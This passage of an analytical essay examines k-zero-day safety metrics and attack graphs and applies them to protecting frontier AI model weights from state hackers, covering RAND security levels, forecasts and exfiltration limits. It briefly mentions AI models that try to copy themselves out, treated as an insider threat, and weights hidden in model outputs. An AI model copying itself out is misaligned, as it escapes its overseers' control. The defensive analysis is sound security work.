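k-zero-day safety doesn't assign probabilities, but it does assume that one attacker rarely has many zero-days at once. How large k must be to stop an attacker depends heavily on how well stocked the attacker is. If the attacker has an exploit for each product with probability p, independently, these are the values of k needed to bring the probability of success along a single path below 1%:

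| Probability of having each exploit | Smallest k that is enough |
| --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 44 |

The highest k in Wang and colleagues' case studies is 4. A stocked attacker from the earlier example would have all four exploits 41% of the time, and the attackers in the Operation Triangulation campaign used four zero-days. A k of 21 would require a long chain of barriers with no shared flaws and no shortcut around them, which seems impractical for most organisations.

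The attacker may not even need all the exploits at once. Attack graphs assume that an attacker never loses a privilege, so they could use one zero-day to enter the network and wait there until they have the next. The main obstacle is that someone may discover the attacker in the meantime.

A high k can still deter a state, because the attacker gives up future value with each exploit it uses. In the earlier example based on Axelrod and Iliev's model, an exploit saved for a rare target was worth about 21 times as much as one attack on an ordinary target. Using the exploit makes it less likely to survive, so each use reduces its expected future value by about 0.9 × (0.87 − 0.31) × 21, or roughly 10 times the value of one ordinary attack.

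If each exploit has this value separately, an operation that needs four zero-days costs about 42, and one that needs ten costs more than 100. Assuming the attack is sure to work, a target worth 100 would justify using up to nine zero-days, while an ordinary target worth 1 would not justify using any. The cost would be lower for a state with several exploits for the same product, since it would still have others if it lost one. On these numbers, a k of 4 protects an ordinary company from a state that has all four exploits, but not the owner of a rare and very valuable asset.

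Wang and colleagues could reply that they only rank networks, which requires weaker assumptions than measuring risk. The ranking does hold for networks with a single path each, because a larger k always gives a lower probability of success unless the attacker is certain to have every exploit. But the benefit of a larger k shrinks as p rises. Raising k from 1 to 3 lowers the probability by a factor of 156 at p = 0.08 but only 1.6 at p = 0.8.

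An attacker who already holds many exploits can reverse the ranking when the network with the higher k has more than one path. In the earlier comparison with a single-path network whose k is 1, a network with k = 2 needed thirteen separate paths to become less safe at p = 0.08. At p = 0.8 it needs only two, because the attacker gets in with probability 1 − (1 − 0.64)² ≈ 0.87, compared with 0.8 for the network with k = 1.

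Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilistic methods are most useful for statements that hold for a wide range of parameter values, such as that one design is more reliable than another. To check a ranking of two designs by k in this way, an administrator can calculate each design's probability of compromise with p at 0.08 and again at 0.8. If the order changes, the administrator has to decide which kind of attacker matters more.

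### Tests against real attacks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to test their metric in practice. A proper test would need records of attacks and details of the networks, including each host's configuration, the firewall rules and the access policies. Both the attacks and the networks would have to be representative. They suggest adding the metric to existing analysis tools to see how well it works. A test involving states would also need a list of the exploits that the attackers held but didn't use, which would be even harder to get.

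Researchers have tested related models on published flaws. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a two-day exercise. They built the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in total. Scripts imitated office workers who clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

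Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, searched the networks for hidden keys. They used only public tools and exploits, and took full control of 40 machines. MulVAL predicted which machines an attacker could control, using a list of flaws from a commercial vulnerability scanner:

| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Compromised | Not compromised | Share compromised |
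| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The teams compromised machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise at more than three times the rate of the others. MulVAL's predictions were correct for 91 of the 199 machines (46%), whereas predicting that no machine would be compromised would have been correct for 80%.

The 74 machines in the top row are ambiguous, because two teams failing for two days doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. The 34 in the bottom row are clear errors with two causes. The scanner missed the flaw that the teams used to compromise each of these machines. But when Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more. For the other 27, it predicted that an attacker could run code only as an ordinary user, because its rules assumed that a remote exploit never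 gives full control by itself. With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40.

The exercise shows what happens when attackers have exploits for flaws that are missing from the graph, whether the cause is a poor scanner or a real zero-day. One Windows flaw from 2008, which the scanner missed, accounted for 24 of the 40 compromised machines. A shared parent node represents this kind of reuse, which a model that treated the 24 machines as independent would not capture. The teams had no zero-days, so the exercise can't show how often attackers have them.

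Placeholder exploits might have prevented many of the 34 errors, but they would probably have made most of the other machines look reachable too. Similarly, when Sommestad and Sandström counted any access to a machine as a successful prediction, MulVAL flagged all 40 compromised machines but also the vast majority of those that survived. A model with placeholders would be useful only if its k or its probabilities could distinguish the compromised machines from the survivors, and the exercise tested only yes-or-no predictions.

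In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) compared 18 ways of combining the CVSS scores of a system's flaws with the time attackers needed for 34 successful attacks. The data came from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They concluded that CVSS data alone do not accurately reflect how long a system takes to compromise. Metrics that used more of the data did better than those that considered only the most severe flaw.

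This is further evidence against deriving the probability of a zero-day from CVSS, since the scores were a poor guide even for published flaws. It is only weak evidence against k, which also depends on a network's weakest point but counts the flaws along a path instead of using severity scores. All 34 attacks succeeded, so the study compares quick break-ins with slow ones and can't show which systems would have resisted attack.

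Zhang and colleagues set the chance that an exploit works once an attacker has it at 0.9. In a later experiment, reported in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe (2020) scanned 1,179 virtual machines for flaws and automatically ran matching public exploits against them. Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Among exploits tried at least ten times, the most reliable targeted the same 2008 Windows flaw as in the Swedish exercise and worked in 40 of 53 attempts. A public version of EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA, worked in 33 of 236.

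The 3.2% is surely too low for a state. Holm and Rodhe left most of the exploits' settings at their defaults, and scanners sometimes report flaws that aren't there. A state can adapt an exploit to its target and practise on a copy. But even the most reliable exploit failed a quarter of the time. If each of a stocked attacker's exploits worked with probability 0.75 and could be tried only once, the chance of getting through three products would fall from 0.512 to about 0.22.

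A future exercise could test the models more directly by giving the attacking teams exploits for flaws that the scanner can't detect. The organisers would then know every exploit each team held, including those it never used. They could give some teams one exploit and others ten, and check whether networks with a higher k resist both groups.

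## What does this mean for estimating the theft of AI model weights?

The weights of a frontier AI model are rare and valuable enough that a state might steal them with exploits it has been saving. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes of storage.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else an AI company owns. Producing them takes training data, research and a great deal of computing power, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Using a stolen copy takes only the computers to run it and the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor could then adapt the copy or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. Many safeguards are also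 part of the weights, so a thief could strip them out and distribute an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so an attack graph uses an OR link to join all the places where the company keeps a copy. Each new place can only raise the probability of theft, as with the backup server in the case study by Wang and colleagues. The loss is also permanent, because the company can't recall the file even if it patches the flaw afterwards.

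Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts hacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level can probably stop operations in the matching category. The budgets in the table come from a summary of RAND's definitions by Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

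| Level | Operations it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to | Independent security layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | 8 |

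The categories describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence agency might run many SL4-type operations a year and reserve its best people and exploits for a few others. Assessing each category separately also avoids averaging petty criminals together with states, which would be misleading.

RAND lists 38 ways to get closer to the weights, from phishing to a military takeover of the building. Two explicitly involve zero-days. One is finding and exploiting individual zero-days, and the other is having direct access to them at scale. RAND separates the two because defending against an attacker with 2 zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop the first attacker, but the second can get past them.

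This is the main reason RAND wants four independent layers at SL4. Even the eight layers of SL5 may not be enough if each requires a different zero-day. The stocked attacker from the previous section would have all eight exploits 17% of the time, and this falls below 1% only if the probability of having each exploit is below about 0.56. RAND doesn't make this calculation, and some layers may involve guards or locked rooms, which a software exploit can't get past.

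### Where RAND's feasibility scores come from

RAND gives each method a score from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who suggested scores, commented on drafts and discussed some of them in workshops. Most gave feedback on only a minority of the methods. The published scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions, not mathematical averages.

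Each score is the likelihood that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with SL1 security. It combines all four events that a successful zero-day attack requires, so it covers whether the flaw exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to.

That is reasonable for deciding which defences belong at which level, but the scores are hard to use in a Bayesian attack graph. A score of 4 doesn't correspond to any stated probability. An analyst also can't tell whether a low score for zero-days means that attackers rarely have them or that they rarely want to use them, and the difference matters a lot for a target as valuable as model weights.

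The experts also disagreed much more about the two stronger categories of attacker, where defenders most need an answer, than about the three weaker ones. Direct access to zero-days at scale was among the most disputed methods. Some experts thought SL3 defences would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND suspects that its assessments are, if anything, too low, because many state attacks never become public. It also warns against judging security by the price of an attack. Having to spend $500,000 to buy or develop a browser exploit, for example, is a real obstacle for a new attacker, but a state that already has the exploit can reuse it for much less.

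### What has changed since 2024

RAND's scores describe what was feasible when the experts gave them, and AI has since changed that. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described how a method of running largely autonomous attacks, first seen in a suspected state campaign, had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A criminal group may now be able to do things that the experts expected only from a state.

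*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard and the main successor to RAND's top level, SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The new standard focuses on work that takes years to plan, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Some of the standard's requirements resemble the advice that follows from k-zero-day safety. Its *Security architecture* calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between facilities, so that one exploit is unlikely to defeat both. Its *Threat model* treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. Such a model may start with privileges that an outside attacker would need several exploits to get.

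RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also extends the framework to the research ideas behind the models. It identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes another five levels. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation. An attack graph of a weight store would miss nearly all of these routes.

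### Which attackers developers expect to stop

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, described two groups as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer had good enough security against these groups, but that it was investing heavily to get there.

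This statement is more useful than a small probability would have been, because readers learn which attackers the safeguards are meant to protect against and aren't led to think that an attack by anyone else is unlikely.

Faisal also describes a *Financial Times* article of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can't see the firewall rules or who holds which credentials. But it barely weakens the conclusion about states, given what Anthropic had written in August.

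### Published estimates of theft

Dean's forecast contains the most detailed published numbers. It defines security at a given level as a 95% chance of stopping one attempt by the matching category of attacker to steal the weights within two months. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading US model in early 2027.

Dean based several of the forecasts partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The forecast doesn't model unknown flaws. It has no list of software, no placeholder exploits and no estimate of how many zero-days China holds, so zero-days affect its results only through the judgement of the people who gave the estimates.

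Dean expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay at SL2 until 2026 and then improve towards SL3, which is close to the rating in the *Financial Times*. This supports Dean's view of how fast security would improve, but not the date of the theft.

Even if the 95% were correct, it would not mean that theft is unlikely over a longer period. If a state made six attempts in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The attempts may not be fully independent. One good defence could defeat them all, which would lower this probability, but the attacker can also learn from each failure, which would raise it.

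Forecasting sites also publish probabilities, but usually for a theft being confirmed or announced rather than for the theft itself. In July 2026, a "swarm" was involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the swarm had taken OpenAI's weights. If investigators would confirm only one such theft in five by the deadline, that 7% would imply a 35% chance of theft. A comment on Mantic raises the same problem with a question about whether a major AI company will announce a theft, since companies have good reasons to play down a breach or keep it secret.

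RAND's scores come closest to treating unknown flaws explicitly. They address zero-days directly, but they rely on expert judgement and don't give a probability of theft. Dean's forecast gives probabilities but treats zero-days only implicitly, and the Metaculus forecast doesn't model them.

### A weight store with two routes

An attack graph can show what difference an explicit treatment of zero-days would make. In this invented example, a company keeps its weights behind three barriers, and an attacker needs a different zero-day to get through each one. Another route, through a supplier or a stolen credential, avoids all three barriers and succeeds with probability 0.05.

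Suppose the attacker has each exploit with probability 0.08, independently of the others, and every exploit works. The attacker gets through the three barriers with probability 0.08³ = 0.000512. If the two routes are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000512)(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0505.

The total is about 5.05%. A fourth barrier cuts the exploit chain's chance of success by a factor of more than twelve, but it lowers the total only to about 5.00%, because nearly all the risk comes from the other route.

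A stocked attacker, who has each exploit with probability 0.8, gets through the three barriers with probability 0.512. The total risk is then 53.6%, and a fourth barrier, which was nearly useless before, lowers it by almost ten percentage points, to 43.9%.

These totals are probably too low for a state, because a state should also be better than most attackers at bribing suppliers and stealing credentials. If the other route succeeds with probability 0.5, the total is about 76% with three barriers and 70% with four.

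The example also shows how much leaving out a route can change the estimate. A graph with only the three barriers would give the first attacker a 0.05% chance of success, about a hundred times too low. Adding the missing route would improve this estimate far more than replacing 0.08 with a better number.

Such routes exist at AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, and being able to query a model is very different from having access to its files.

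A rival can get some of a model's capabilities without entering the company's network. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of training their own models on billions of tokens, or fragments of text, taken from the answers of US models. The weight store's graph doesn't cover this method because the weights never leave the store. But the method may affect a state's decision to use its exploits, since stealing the weights is worth less to a state that can already get some of the model's capabilities this way.

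### Comparing two designs and certifying one

Suppose the company can afford either a fourth barrier or stricter control of suppliers and credentials, which would halve the risk of that route to 0.025:

| Design | Exploit probability 0.08 | Exploit probability 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three barriers | 5.05% | 53.6% |
| Four barriers | 5.00% | 43.9% |
| Three barriers and stricter control of suppliers and credentials | 2.55% | 52.4% |

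Stricter control works better against the first attacker, and the fourth barrier works better against the second. The better choice changes when the probability of having each exploit is about 0.34. For a state that has been collecting exploits for years, a higher probability seems the safer guess.

Attack graphs are good for this comparison because mistakes that affect both designs equally tend to matter less. The comparison can still go wrong if one design opens a route missing from the graph, for example if the fourth barrier is a product whose supplier gets remote access to the network.

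It is much harder to certify that theft by a state is unlikely. To show a regulator that the risk is below 1% a year, the company would have to show that the state is unlikely to have the right exploits, that no unlisted route adds even one percentage point, and that these estimates account for repeated attempts over the whole year. In the example, the supplier and credential route alone has a probability of 0.05, which is as much a guess as the 0.08. That is five times the limit, and adding barriers does not reduce it.

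The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a defender would need to see about 300 independent attempts, all of them failures. No AI company is likely to have seen that many serious attempts by states, and some attempts may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

An assessor could still issue a narrower certificate, confirming that a company has specific defences, that no route in the graph needs fewer than a certain number of zero-days, and that testers with a given set of exploits failed to reach the weights. These facts are useful and others can check them, but none of them shows how many exploits a state holds.

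### Designs that assume some exploits succeed

Another approach is to accept that an attacker may reach the weights, but to make them hard to take away. This suits weights better than it suits secrets such as passwords, because weights are so large. Dean's forecast assumes that an attacker would have to move about 2 terabytes in a month, an average of about 0.8 megabytes per second.

If the connection out of the weight store can carry only 10 kilobytes per second, the same copy takes more than six years. Attackers can shorten this by compressing the weights, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. A file a tenth of the size would take between seven and eight months. Defenders with only a 1% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day would still have about a 90% chance of noticing it before it finished.

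The strength of such a limit depends mainly on the size of the file and the capacity of the connection, which the company can measure, unlike a state's stockpile. RAND includes hardware limits on output in SL4, partly because a software limit could itself have a flaw. The proposed SL5 standard requires a physical limit around the weights that would prevent their theft even if other security measures failed.

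In the example, suppose a limit on outgoing data stops four out of five attackers who reach the weights, however they got in. With three barriers, this lowers the total risk from 5.05% to about 1.0% for the first attacker and from 53.6% to 10.7% for the stocked one. The limit reduces risk more than either of the other improvements for both attackers, so the company can choose it without deciding which kind of attacker it faces. A graph that ends when the attacker gains control of the weight store would not show this benefit, because it leaves out the last step of the theft.

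The limit helps this much only if every attack route goes through the same exit. An insider who carries out a storage device avoids the limit, as does an attacker who finds another copy on a less protected machine. The proposed standard allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, so the company also has to protect those media and their keys. A limit on data would also do almost nothing to protect research ideas, which are small enough to pass on in a conversation.

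Serving customers creates a further difficulty because the model has to send out large amounts of text. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this problem by assuming that the attacker already has full control of the server that runs the model. Such an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, which a popular model produces in very large numbers. But the server's work is fairly predictable, so a separate system can check whether the answers match what the model should have produced. The method doesn't cover theft through hidden signals such as the timing of messages, theft from a developer's laptop, or theft of the hardware.

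RAND's description of SL5 combines several of these ideas. Apart from the copies in use, the company would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The company would still need to patch its software and add barriers, since each barrier increases the number of exploits an attacker needs. But the safety of the weights would no longer depend entirely on a guess about which exploits a state has.
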